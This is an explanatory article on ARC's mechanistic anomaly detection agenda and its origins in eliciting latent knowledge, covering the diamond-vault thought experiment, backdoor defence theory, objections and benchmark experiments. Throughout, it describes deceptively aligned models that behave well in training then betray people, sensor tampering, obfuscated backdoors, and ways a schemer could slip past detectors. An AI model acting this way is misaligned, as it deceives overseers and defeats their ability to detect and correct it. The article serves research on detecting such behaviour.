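# Mechanistic anomaly detection as a more tractable research target than eliciting latent knowledge

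## Why ARC turned from eliciting latent knowledge to detecting anomalies, 2021–2022

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed way to supervise machine-learning models. A detector flags an output if the model produced it for different reasons than its outputs on a trusted set, a reference set on which people assume the model behaves normally. The idea grew out of work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about the world even when people cannot check the answer. Both come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend.

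The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its account of ELK in December 2021. By November 2022 it had put almost all its effort into a single approach to the problem, which Paul Christiano explained in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal essay on joint work with his ARC colleague Mark Xu. Christiano thought that anomaly detection might solve ELK, and that it was a better subject for experiments than ELK. Either claim could turn out right without the other. ARC itself worked on theory, so his advice about experiments was mainly for other people.

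### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and actuators that no person could operate it well. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. A search procedure then goes through many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage people would rate as good.

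The diamond may appear in that footage because it is still in the room, or because the actions replaced it with a fake or interfered with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. People rate only what they see, so the search doesn't favor plans that protect the diamond over plans that only make it look safe. This kind of failure is called measurement tampering, which means making sensors or other measurements look good when the thing they measure is not. Extra cameras would help for a while, but ARC wanted a method that would still work against a system able to defeat all of them.

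The predictor should contain the missing information. If it correctly forecasts the picture from a hacked camera, something in its computation must reflect the hacking, which is roughly what ARC means by "knowing". Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can understand what happened, and hope that it still answers truthfully in hard ones.

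That hope fails if training produces the wrong kind of reporter. A direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal variables and converts it into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. On the easy cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give identical answers and training doesn't favor either one. If the human labels contain any mistakes, the simulator scores better because it copies them. The two reporters give different answers later, when a stronger AI tampers in a way no person could notice and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

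Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later formalized this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model the training environment as a graph of causes, decisions and rewards, in which the reward cannot depend directly on anything hidden from the developers. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The result is narrower than the title suggests, because such training could still usually produce honest agents, and the theorem does not cover methods that examine how a model arrives at its answers.

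### From simple fixes to reasons

ARC looked for a fix on paper, through a game in which a "builder" proposed a training strategy and a "breaker" described a possible world, however unlikely, where it would fail. One proposal was to penalise complicated reporters, on the reasoning that a human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person while a translator needs only a sort of dictionary. The breaker responded with a predictor that models the world in terms of low-level physics. A dictionary from atoms to diamonds might be longer than the model of a person, in which case the penalty would favour the simulator.

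ARC also sought ideas from outsiders through a contest in January and February 2022. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, with 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Most entries explored ideas ARC had already considered. One prize-winning idea was to require a reporter's answers to change smoothly. For example, a robber might raise a fake screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. A human simulator's answer would change abruptly on the tenth attempt, while a direct translator would give almost the same answer for the ninth and tenth. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but reverses what it describes, so a direct translator's answers would also change abruptly.

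ARC kept an idea from an appendix to its 2021 report. Any plausible reporter will give consistent answers. For instance, if it says a diamond is in the room at minute ten, it will usually say the diamond is there at minute eleven. The direct translator's answers are consistent because of the predictor's internal structure, whereas the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent story to fit the footage. Tracing the reason for the consistency, if that were possible, would distinguish the two. Christiano and colleagues said this was probably the approach that excited them most, but admitted that they could not say what a "reason" was.

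A year later they still could not, but they had decided to focus on this question. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of paulfchristiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano wrote that ARC had begun with simple options that required no philosophical groundwork and had now given up on "the easy outs". ARC still had to define formally what it means for something to happen for the typical reason. On the theoretical side, then, it turned to anomaly detection to take up the part it had been putting off, rather than to retreat to an easier problem. Xu was still working on that part in July 2023, when Filan (2023) interviewed him.

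### What counts as a mechanistic anomaly

The new plan starts from a set of cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. Researchers look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why the model predicts that the pictures will stay the same. People need not be able to understand this explanation. Suppose it is that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays put. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the atoms have not stayed put, and the picture is unchanged because the robber chose a fake that looks the same.

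Christiano argued that even a replica of the diamond correct to the last atom would not fit the normal explanation for what the camera shows. Atoms normally stay where they are because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here a very large disturbance happened to end in the same configuration. He added that if a robber could somehow keep the diamond appearing on camera for entirely normal reasons, we might as well define that as not having stolen it.

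The general definition in the Alignment Research Center essay uses a function f that assigns a number to each input. One can think of f as the model together with some property of its output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. There is a training set D, which serves as the trusted set, and on it f varies around its mean, E[f]. Then comes a new input, x∗. The question is how much of the difference

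f(x∗) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation of f on D, and how much comes from reasons that are new. Suppose that f averages 0 on D and equals 50 on x∗. If the familiar reasons account for 48 of the 50, there is little to worry about. If they account for 2, the model has done something that its record on D does not explain, and the detector should flag it.

Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that are unlike the others. If the vault's lights fail and a red emergency lamp comes on, the picture will look unlike any in D. But if the model still locates the diamond by the same computation as always, there is no mechanistic anomaly. An input can also look routine but activate a part of the model that was inactive on the rest of D.

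### Why it looked like the better subject for experiments

Christiano's main argument was that existing models already posed hard anomaly detection problems but not hard instances of ELK. A hard instance of ELK needs a model for which the human simulator is easier to learn than the direct translator, perhaps because the model's picture of the world is very large or very different from ours. In 2021, ARC had said that models were too weak to test such problems well, and gave this as a reason to work theoretically.

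One can build a miniature vault instead, but it is too easy a test of ELK. Because the experimenter knows what really happens in a toy world, they can label some cases of tampering and train a classifier to separate them from the honest ones. Christiano expected this simple approach to work, since he saw very little reason for a human simulator to be the easier thing to learn in such a setting. Its success would tell us almost nothing about a system that understands more than the people labelling its data.

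The same toy world becomes difficult once the labels are gone. An anomaly detector sees only normal cases, and must then judge a new case by whether the model handled it in the normal way. A critic could fairly call this an artificial handicap. I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

 also the handicap that real supervisors would face, since nobody can label tampering that nobody can detect. Christiano thought it fairly likely that a solution found this way would carry over to harder cases of ELK, though in 2022 he had no experiment to support that.

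His comparison also concerns the models of 2022, so this part of the case for studying anomalies instead gets weaker as models grow strong enough to pose hard instances of ELK. Christiano and colleagues had worried in 2021 that there might be little time between experiments on ELK becoming straightforward and solutions becoming urgent.

Anomaly detection may also be easier in a sense that depends on its purpose. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training only because this serves a different goal, which it may pursue later. The Alignment Research Center essay gives the example of a model that predicts videos but selects its outputs to bring about as many paperclips as possible. It predicts accurately in training because that is how it survives, but after deployment it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. On the training set it always decides to be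 honest, so its answers vary with its beliefs about the world, whereas during the rebellion they vary with its strategy. Christiano hoped that a detector could pick up that change, so that people could shut the system down and retrain it on that case.

A detector can serve this purpose even if it flags everything new. Suppose that nobody tried to rob the vault in any of the training cases, and that the AI then stops a real robber with an ingenious defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never operated in training, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag a hacked camera. A reviewer who looks into flagged cases can tolerate some false positives, meaning harmless outputs that the detector flags. But a solution to ELK has to give the right answer even out of distribution, in situations of a kind that the reference data did not contain.

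So anomaly detection has this advantage when used as a safeguard against deception, but not when the goal is ELK. Even as a safeguard it has limits. Christiano noted that a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe in some settings, and that people may be unable to judge a flagged case properly.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition that Christiano cited, participants received a model "at rest" and had to determine whether it contained a backdoor, or construct an input that would set it off, without ever seeing an attack. Christiano preferred a task in which the detector receives both the model and the triggering input, and only has to recognise the input as an attack. He expected this to be "radically easier".

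### Three kinds of test problem

The first test Christiano proposed used backdoors. An experimenter trains a model to do a task on a clean dataset D, and also trains it to output large numbers on a second dataset, D∗, whose inputs contain the trigger. The backdoor should barely affect the model's behaviour on D. The detector is given D and must pick out inputs whose output is large because of the backdoor. Even a tiny model can then contain two clearly different mechanisms, and researchers can easily check whether a detection method works. A reader on the forum asked why the detector could not simply memorise the known attacks. Xu replied that the defender has to specify the defence before the attacker picks which input to backdoor. Christiano thought that reliably succeeding under that rule would be real evidence that we can tell a model's mechanisms apart.

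The drawback is that somebody has deliberately added the second mechanism. Christiano therefore also suggested looking for behaviour that an ordinary language model already produces in more than one way. For example, a character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the information, or because it represents the character as ignorant or as a liar. The test is whether a detector given many examples of one mechanism can flag the other when it first appears. He hoped that such pairs would also help researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how networks compute their outputs, tell whether they were making progress.

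His remaining proposal was to build toy worlds that resemble the vault. In one of them, a diamond sits on a pressure plate in a grid of walls and movable rocks, with two cameras pointed at it. A robot moves around and pushes objects. After 200 time steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A model learns to predict the cameras' colour readings and the plate's weight reading from the starting position and the robot's actions. The detector must distinguish runs in which the diamond stayed in place from runs in which diamond-coloured objects ended up in front of the cameras and something else of the right weight ended up on the plate. One could then choose plans in which the robot traps the robber rather than plans that merely fool the sensors.

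The three involve a tradeoff between convenience and relevance. The backdoor task has the clearest scoring but least resembles the distinction ARC cared about. The grid world has the structure of the original problem, but it is small enough for the experimenter to know the truth about everything in it.

### What the plan depended on

ARC still wanted to solve ELK, and anomaly detection was its plan for doing so. The plan required a definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations for what a large model does, neither of which existed yet. ARC's candidate for the definition was the heuristic argument, which works like a proof except that further considerations can overturn its conclusion. On the forum, paulfchristiano wrote that the approach was most likely to fail at defining explanations or at finding them. He was more confident in the choice of research focus than in his particular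 idea for handling out-of-distribution situations.

Christiano was even franker about finding explanations, writing in the Alignment Research Center essay that there was a "good chance" this step would prove impossible, by ARC's plan or any other. He still saw reasons to continue. Researchers had plausible ways to begin, such as learning the features that a model uses and working backwards through it. The known examples that defeat those methods also seemed to him to be cases in which ordinary training could not produce a direct translator even from correct labels. If he is right, those examples are obstacles for every approach to ELK, not just this one. That is a reason to prefer anomaly detection to the other approaches, but it does not show that any of them will work.

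## ARC's attempt to solve the problem in theory, and the objections, 2022–2025

ARC planned to define formally what an explanation is, use explanations to detect anomalies, and then find explanations for large models automatically. In late 2022 it spent about a third of its research on the definition and another third on detection, according to the Alignment Research Center essay. If finding explanations were the only obstacle, ARC would have reduced ELK to a purely algorithmic problem, which Christiano thought would be an exciting contribution.

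### Explanations that fall short of proof

ARC did not expect to prove that a complex model will behave in a certain way, so it looked for something weaker than a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) started from mathematicians' habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

Twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two, are a standard example of how further considerations can overturn a heuristic argument. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If whether n is prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is, about one number in (ln N)² would begin a twin pair, and there would be infinitely many pairs, which nobody has proved. But when n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime, so the estimate goes up. The first estimate was reasonable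 given what the argument had taken into account.

A heuristic estimator is a procedure that turns heuristic arguments into estimates. Christiano and colleagues listed conditions that a good estimator should meet and described a simple version that proved inadequate. The main problem they left open was whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

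ARC's working example for neural networks was cumulant propagation. This method starts with the means, variances and correlations of the inputs, calculates the same statistics for the next layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. The correlations that matter to the result then serve as its explanation. ARC also thought that causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing claims about how a network works, might supply a usable definition of an explanation.

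### The detection rule

If ARC had its explanations, then in the simplest case they would show that the diamond appears safe in training for several separate reasons, each accounting for a known share of cases. People do not know which reasons are bad, but if they prepared the data carefully, they may be confident that the bad ones together account for less than a small fraction ε of cases. A set of reasons is plausibly good if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour in training, since any such set might be the complete list of good reasons. The detector therefore flags a new input if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

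The shares below are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share in training | Result with ε = 0.01 | Result with ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to rob the vault | 0.60 | Pass | Pass |
| An ordinary guard stopped the robber | 0.39 | Pass | Pass |
| A clever defence stopped the robber | 0.006 | Flag | Pass |
| Somebody tampered with the sensors | 0.004 | Flag | Flag |
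| A defence never seen in training | 0 | Flag | Flag |

With ε = 0.01, the absence of a robbery and the ordinary guard together explain 0.99 of cases, which is just enough for a plausibly good set. That set explains neither the clever defence nor the tampering, so the detector flags both. With ε = 0.005, a set has to explain 0.995 of cases. A set that leaves out only tampering explains 0.996, but one that leaves out only the clever defence explains 0.994, which is too few. Every plausibly good set therefore includes the clever defence, and the detector lets it pass.

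When the reasons are this separate, the rule in effect flags any reason whose share in training is ε or less. It can work perfectly only if tampering is rarer than every harmless reason we want to allow, and nothing guarantees that. Lowering ε too far, for example to 0.003, would let the tampering pass as well, because the other reasons alone would no longer explain enough of the training cases. A defence never seen in training has a share of zero, so the detector flags it whatever ε is.

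Christiano worried more about false positives from new defences than about those from rare but familiar reasons. As an example of the rare but familiar kind, he imagined that a billion equally important kinds of object permanence keep the diamond in view, and that ε is one in a billion. The detector then cannot distinguish any single kind from tampering. He considered such false positives mild and manageable. One could clean the data further and lower ε, or ask the AI for a range of plans whose reasons resemble the normal mix.

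Real explanations will not divide into a neat list, so Christiano proposed applying the same rule to "sub-explanations", which keep some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and ignore others. For this to work, choosing a sub-explanation must be like picking terms from a sum. If one could instead accept or reject individual cases at will, the rule would no longer separate good reasons from bad ones.

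### The AI that waits for day 50

In the July 2023 interview, Filan asked Xu about an AI that plans from the start to behave well until day 50 and then take over. On day 50, it follows the plan it has always had, so there may be no new mechanism to detect.

Xu replied with a version in which training stops at day 40. An explanation of why the AI behaved well in training has to include the fact that it checked the date and always found it was before day 50. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so that explanation no longer applies. The detector can flag this without anyone knowing what the AI is about to do. But Xu pointed out that the same reasoning would flag a harmless model that was trained before 2024 and then encountered a 2024 date for the first time.

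Xu therefore divided the problem in two. For in-distribution detection, where new inputs are assumed to come from the same distribution as the trusted set, he thought it acceptable to flag every mechanism that had not appeared in training. If people have a million clean samples, a betrayal much more common than one in a million would probably have appeared among them. The AI can therefore betray people only very rarely, and the detector will flag it when it does. Xu argued that false positives should also be limited to around one in a million, since any more common mechanism would already be on the list of accepted ones. If reviewers find a flagged case harmless, they can add its mechanism to the list.

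The false positive rate depends on how many mechanisms there are. Any one mechanism that never appeared in a million samples is probably rare, but a model may have many rare mechanisms. If it had a million equally common mechanisms, a million samples would miss about 37% of them, and the detector would flag about 37% of new inputs. Xu's estimate is plausible only if the model handles most inputs with a fairly small set of general methods. He expected something like this, and gave the example of a model that adds larger numbers than it saw in training by the same algorithm. But ARC had yet to define how finely to divide mechanisms.

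Out-of-distribution detection also has to handle events that require a new response. If a meteor is heading for Earth, people want the AI to do something unprecedented to deflect it, but not to use the distraction to start a rebellion. Filan could not see what notion of a mechanism would separate the two behaviors. Xu called this an "extremely valid objection".

### Two sensors and a common cause

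Christiano proposed fixing this by using more than one sensor. Suppose a camera watches the diamond and a pressure plate weighs it. If a defence succeeds, even a novel one, the diamond itself produces both readings, whereas a robber who tampers with the sensors has to fake each one separately. The detector should therefore look for a common cause of the two readings and ignore how the diamond was kept safe. Xu described the goal as having the diamond appear on camera for the normal reason while allowing it to be there for any reason.

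He explained the method to Filan with a numerical example. If each sensor reports a diamond half the time and the two are independent, both should report one in 25% of cases. In training, both do so in 50% of cases, because both report the diamond when it is there and neither does when it is not. An explanation of the training data has to include the diamond as the cause of this agreement. It can leave out both sensors going wrong at once, since this almost never happened in training.

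On a new input, the detector looks for a set of mechanisms that still explains the training data and each sensor's reading separately, but does not explain why both sensors report a diamond. It flags the input if it finds one. If the AI built a wall to stop a robber, the set must include the wall to explain either reading. Because the wall keeps the diamond safe, the link from training then explains why the sensors agree, and the detector does not flag the input. If somebody tampered with both sensors, the set can include each act of tampering but leave out their combination, so the detector flags the input.

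In Xu's miniature version, the AI can flip any of five levers for one dollar each. The first three together build the wall, the fourth switches on one sensor, and the fifth switches on the other. A search for the cheapest way to get two good readings will pick the last two levers, and the test is meant to rule out that plan.

Filan objected that an AI which wants both sensors to report a diamond is itself a common cause of the readings. Xu answered that a wish is not a detailed enough mechanism, because the AI still has to interfere with each sensor, but he admitted that he found this area confusing. The repair also requires that the causal paths from the diamond to the two readings share no later step. If both readings pass through one recorder, the recorder is a common cause too, and a robber who falsifies its contents could pass the test. Christiano had mostly put the idea aside until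 ARC knew more about how its explanations would work. Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome of the whole effort was "we just get nothing", but he expected ARC's approach, if it was right, to solve both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution problems.

### The backdoor game

ARC did get exact results about a simpler problem, backdoors. ARC researcher Jacob Hilton and Xu gave the reason for studying them in the title of a 2024 post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. A backdoored model and a deceptive one both behave well on almost all inputs and badly on a few.

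*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a given class. A random draw from the distribution then fixes the trigger. Knowing the trigger, the attacker picks a second function from the same class. This function must give a different output from the original on the trigger, but can differ from it on at most a share ε of inputs. This ε is unrelated to the ε in the detection rule. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which. It can examine the function's full description. A class of functions is defendable if some strategy wins with high probability even against an attacker who knows that strategy.

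A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time exactly when ε is small compared with one divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones, so it measures how flexible the class is. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the attacker must be limited to changing far fewer than one input in a thousand.

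In the winning strategy, the defender learns from a small random sample of the function's outputs to predict the output on the suspect input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Because the samples are small, they usually miss the few inputs that the attacker changed, so the vote recovers the original function's output. The defender rejects the input if the actual output differs from the vote.

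The results are different when the defender must finish in a reasonable time, which here means polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can efficiently protect any class that an algorithm can efficiently learn. But if certain widely held cryptographic assumptions are true, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially any program that runs in reasonable time. The attacker uses obfuscation, which makes a program's workings unreadable without changing its behaviour. A defender given both the altered program and the trigger can then do barely better than guess.

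Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, have a much faster defence. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions on the suspect input's path through the tree. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must lie on an unusually long path, which ordinary inputs rarely follow. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million goes through 30 or more questions. This defence uses the tree's structure and needs no examples of the tree's behaviour, which makes it closer to what ARC wanted than relearning the function.

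The results on tractability are mixed. They partly support Christiano's view that recognising an attack as it happens is easier than searching a model for a backdoor beforehand, since in 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant backdoors that no efficient defender can detect without seeing the trigger. But having the trigger is not enough for every class. The negative theorem concerns the worst case and does not imply that ordinary training produces obfuscated networks, though ARC takes that possibility seriously. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives obfuscation as the reason for watching a network throughout training and recording structure as it forms, instead of interpreting the finished weights.

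The positive results require the trigger to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could easily hide a backdoor, and a deceptive model may well choose when to misbehave. The general defence also succeeds without tracing the reasons for the model's output. Xu had already told Filan that ordinary techniques such as fine-tuning and regularisation were strong competitors in experiments on anomaly detection, which made it hard to tell whether mechanistic methods were making progress.

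### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of the plan. ARC supported him in writing up his criticisms in three posts, which its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends. Matolcsi doubted that ARC could find the explanations it needed, and he also saw problems with anomaly detection itself.

One objection concerned false positives. For example, a robber might send a swarm of nanobots to lift the diamond, and the AI might build its own swarm to shoot them down, so that the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that, without nanobots in the training data, any definition would count this as the usual reason the diamond appears safe and still count tampering as unusual. His former colleagues agreed that a detector relying only on examples would sometimes flag harmless events, but they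 expected this mainly in outlandish cases. Matolcsi suspected that a slightly different type of drill might be enough to cause a false alarm.

Christiano's rule flags any defence with a new mechanism, so the dispute is over how different a drill must be to count as a new mechanism. Matolcsi acknowledged that the disagreement was hard to state properly without an algorithm to argue about. ARC also acknowledged in its later overview that nobody had turned anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. Hilton, replying to Matolcsi, named false positives among the objections that weighed most with him, but added that Christiano still thought ARC could overcome them.

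ARC often avoided the question of what counts as an anomaly by assuming that people already had a slow model they trusted. They would then train a faster model to give the same answers, and the detector would have to flag cases where the fast model's answer differed from the slow one's, without running the slow one. ARC called this safe distillation. Matolcsi agreed that it makes the problem well defined but could not see how the slow model would help to solve it. For example, a neural network might usually pick the same chess moves as a program that searches every possible continuation. Explaining that agreement would require matching parts of the network to parts of the search, and he could not imagine what the matches would be.

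The chess case is extreme, but he expected the same difficulty when the slow model reasons at length in words or looks things up on the internet while the fast one answers immediately. If he is right, anomaly detection stays hard even with a settled definition of an anomaly, which weakens the idea that ARC's difficulties are mainly about definitions.

By then ARC had developed the two-sensor repair into a test based on incomplete actions. If the AI tampers with two cameras, deleting half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal. If the AI is honestly defending the diamond, deleting half of its actions may let the robber succeed, but the cameras will still agree. A detector could therefore use the predictor to simulate many partial versions of a plan and flag the plan if any version produced conflicting pictures.

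Matolcsi thought this clever but described two kinds of cases where it fails. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and half of that plan might produce no tampering, so the pictures would never conflict. In the second case, a robber attacks the cameras while an honest AI defends them. Half of the defence would leave one camera working and the other compromised, and the detector would flag the honest AI. ARC accepted the second case as a weakness and had no answer to it. The number of partial plans is also a problem, since a plan of 40 actions has about a trillion, but Matolcsi expected that an efficient search could handle this.

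He saw little connection between this test and heuristic arguments. ARC hoped to delete parts of an explanation instead of physical actions, which might also deal with the hired accomplices, but he knew of no concrete proposal for this. He was more positive about cruder experiments in which researchers delete parts of a model's input or add noise to its internal activity, then look for signs of deception. These experiments don't require ARC's theory, so testing for inconsistency could be useful even if the rest of the plan fails.

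His last objection concerned deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, always does whatever serves its long-term goal, so it behaves well in training and betrays people later for the same reason. A definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to cover new situations may also cover the betrayal, while a narrow one will cause constant false alarms. Filan had made much the same point to Xu in 2023.

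Xu's answer about day 50 works against a schemer that never betrayed anyone in training, because its decision to behave well stayed constant during training and then changed. Matolcsi pointed out that a schemer might already have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion. Under Christiano's rule, ε has to be larger than the share of such acts in the trusted set. If they made up 1% of the set, the detector would also have to treat as suspect every harmless reason behind 1% of cases or fewer.

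## Experiments on anomaly detection and what they found, 2023–2026

Researchers outside ARC began building test problems in 2023. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering, including one modelled on the diamond in the vault. EleutherAI, a non-profit group, trained language models to answer correctly in one context and make predictable mistakes in another.

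### The vault as a Python program

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for testing detectors. Each example in the vault dataset is a short Python program that starts with a list holding a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then each run a few lines of code that may alter the list. Three checks at the end measure the shine and hardness of the contents and look for the word "Diamond" in the printed list. In one example, all three checks pass although the robber has taken the diamond. An equally hard rock left in the list passes the hardness check, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks, for shine and the word "Diamond", so that they always report a diamond.

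A language model first learns to predict the results of the checks. The researchers must then use it to separate programs that pass because the diamond is there from programs that pass because of tampering. They have 5,000 trusted programs, simple enough to rule out tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, every check passes but the diamond is missing, and the detector has no labels identifying these programs.

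Another dataset contains stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may plan to fool the auditor instead. Another contains functions that pass their tests, some of them incorrect. For example, a function meant to add two numbers may return twice the first one, which passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The remaining dataset is an artificial text-rewriting task.

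Roger and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector correctly ranks a randomly chosen genuine success and a randomly chosen case of tampering. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

For comparison, they also trained a classifier on the true labels. It handled the vault programs easily and was almost perfect on the stories, which fits Christiano's prediction that toy worlds pose little difficulty with labels. Without labels, four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault, but none came close to the classifier on the stories. Nothing worked well on the functions, where the model was poor even at predicting test results and so may not have contained enough information for any detector to use.

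The technique that worked best on the stories relied on failed tampering. If the bank's website shows the profit but a phone call to the bank does not confirm it, somebody may have tampered with one measurement and missed the other. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise such disagreements, then used it to look for successful tampering. The technique requires several measurements and some examples of failed tampering, so it is more specialised than the detector Christiano had described.

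They also tried exclusion fine-tuning, which resembles his two-sensor repair. They train the model to predict each measurement and also whether all of them look good. For the second prediction, they leave out untrusted cases in which any measurement looks bad. Training on those cases would teach the model to track each act of tampering, and without them the prediction might depend on the diamond alone. The technique did poorly on the stories.

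### Alice and Bob

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers as correctly as it can when the prompt names Alice, but follows a faulty rule when the prompt names Bob. Bob's rule for addition adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so the model accepts that 12 + 14 = 36. His rule for geography places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, which is sometimes right by accident.

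The anomaly detector was trained only on Alice's easy questions, those in the easiest quarter of each dataset. A probe on each layer of the model learned to predict the answer. The detector recorded the typical pattern of probe outputs across the layers and scored each new input by how far its outputs departed from that pattern. The test was to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, so even the normal test cases were harder than the training cases. With the best type of probe, the AUROC averaged 94% over 11 of the datasets, ranging from 78% on science questions to 100% on several kinds of arithmetic.

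Mallen and Belrose also tried ELK directly on the same models. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on Alice's easy questions, then applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best type of probe averaged 72%, while the models scored 80% on hard questions when answering as Alice. The probes therefore recovered much of the models' latent knowledge, but detecting that a model had switched to Bob was easier than extracting the right answer from it.

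This somewhat supports Christiano's view that anomaly detection is more tractable, though the two scores measure different tasks. The detector could also have scored perfectly just by picking up a name, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob".

### What 94% would mean in use

A detector that gives only a "flag" or "pass" result, catches 90% of bad outputs, and flags 1% of harmless ones has an AUROC of 0.945, about the average for the quirky models. If a model produces a million outputs, of which ten are bad, the detector catches nine of the ten and flags about 10,000 harmless outputs, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about nine in a million.

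Checking 10,000 outputs to stop nine disasters may be reasonable, provided that reviewers can recognise a disaster, but shutting the system down at every flag would not be. The AUROC is not enough to decide which detector to use here, because it averages over all thresholds and rare failures call for a very strict one. Mallen and Belrose noted that choosing a threshold may be hard for a detector that has seen only easy cases, since it also has to treat honest answers to hard questions as normal.

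### Jenner's case for more experiments

Erik Jenner made the fullest argument for this kind of work in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a forum post he published with Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels in April 2024. Jenner was happy for ARC to look for a principled definition of "reasons", but in the meantime he wanted other researchers to build increasingly hard benchmarks and find detectors that do well on them.

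Jenner mainly compared mechanistic anomaly detection with mechanistic interpretability, not with ELK. Researchers can easily count how many planted anomalies a detector finds, whereas it is difficult to measure whether somebody has understood a network. They could therefore make gradual progress with ordinary machine learning methods, and borrow data and techniques from fields such as backdoor detection. Few people were working on anomaly detection with catastrophic risks in mind. Jenner could name four groups: ARC, which worked mostly on theory; Redwood, which had no concrete plans to follow up its benchmark; EleutherAI; and his own group, whose members often worked on it only part-time.

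These are good reasons to prefer anomaly detection to interpretability, but not to prefer it to ELK. Mallen and Belrose had tested anomaly detection and ELK on the same quirky models, so ELK had a convenient benchmark too.

Jenner also thought that a detector could work without the human understanding that interpretability aims for. Suppose a network predicts the vault's camera footage, and some of its components track the diamond while others track any screen in front of the lens. Researchers study the network on trusted inputs, where nobody uses a screen, and find that the diamond components are enough to explain its predictions. They do not need to know that these components track the diamond. On a new input, they check whether the same components explain the prediction. If the components do not, some other part of the network must have affected the output, and the detector flags the input.

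A reader objected that this would not catch a human simulator. If the model has always worked by predicting what a person would believe, the same components produce its answers about both normal and tampered footage. Jenner agreed that the method needs something more wherever people cannot supervise, even with AI help. That could be interpretability after all, or an assumption about how training generalises, like the one behind the two-sensor repair. Where people can verify a case with enough effort, he thought they might collect a trusted set broad enough that flagging everything outside it would be acceptable.

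Five of the twelve projects Jenner listed concern benchmarks, partly along the lines Christiano had suggested in 2022. For instance, Jenner wanted a better stand-in for deceptive alignment than a backdoor. An experimenter trains a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model would misbehave without having done so in training. Further training on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but it would be pointless against a schemer, because the trusted data is more of what the schemer was already trained on.

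Five more projects concern methods. One adapts Christiano's detection rule by searching for any explanation that works on the trusted data but fails on the new input. Another uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The last two are stress tests, one of which would train a model against a detector to see whether the model stops tampering or just learns to avoid being flagged.

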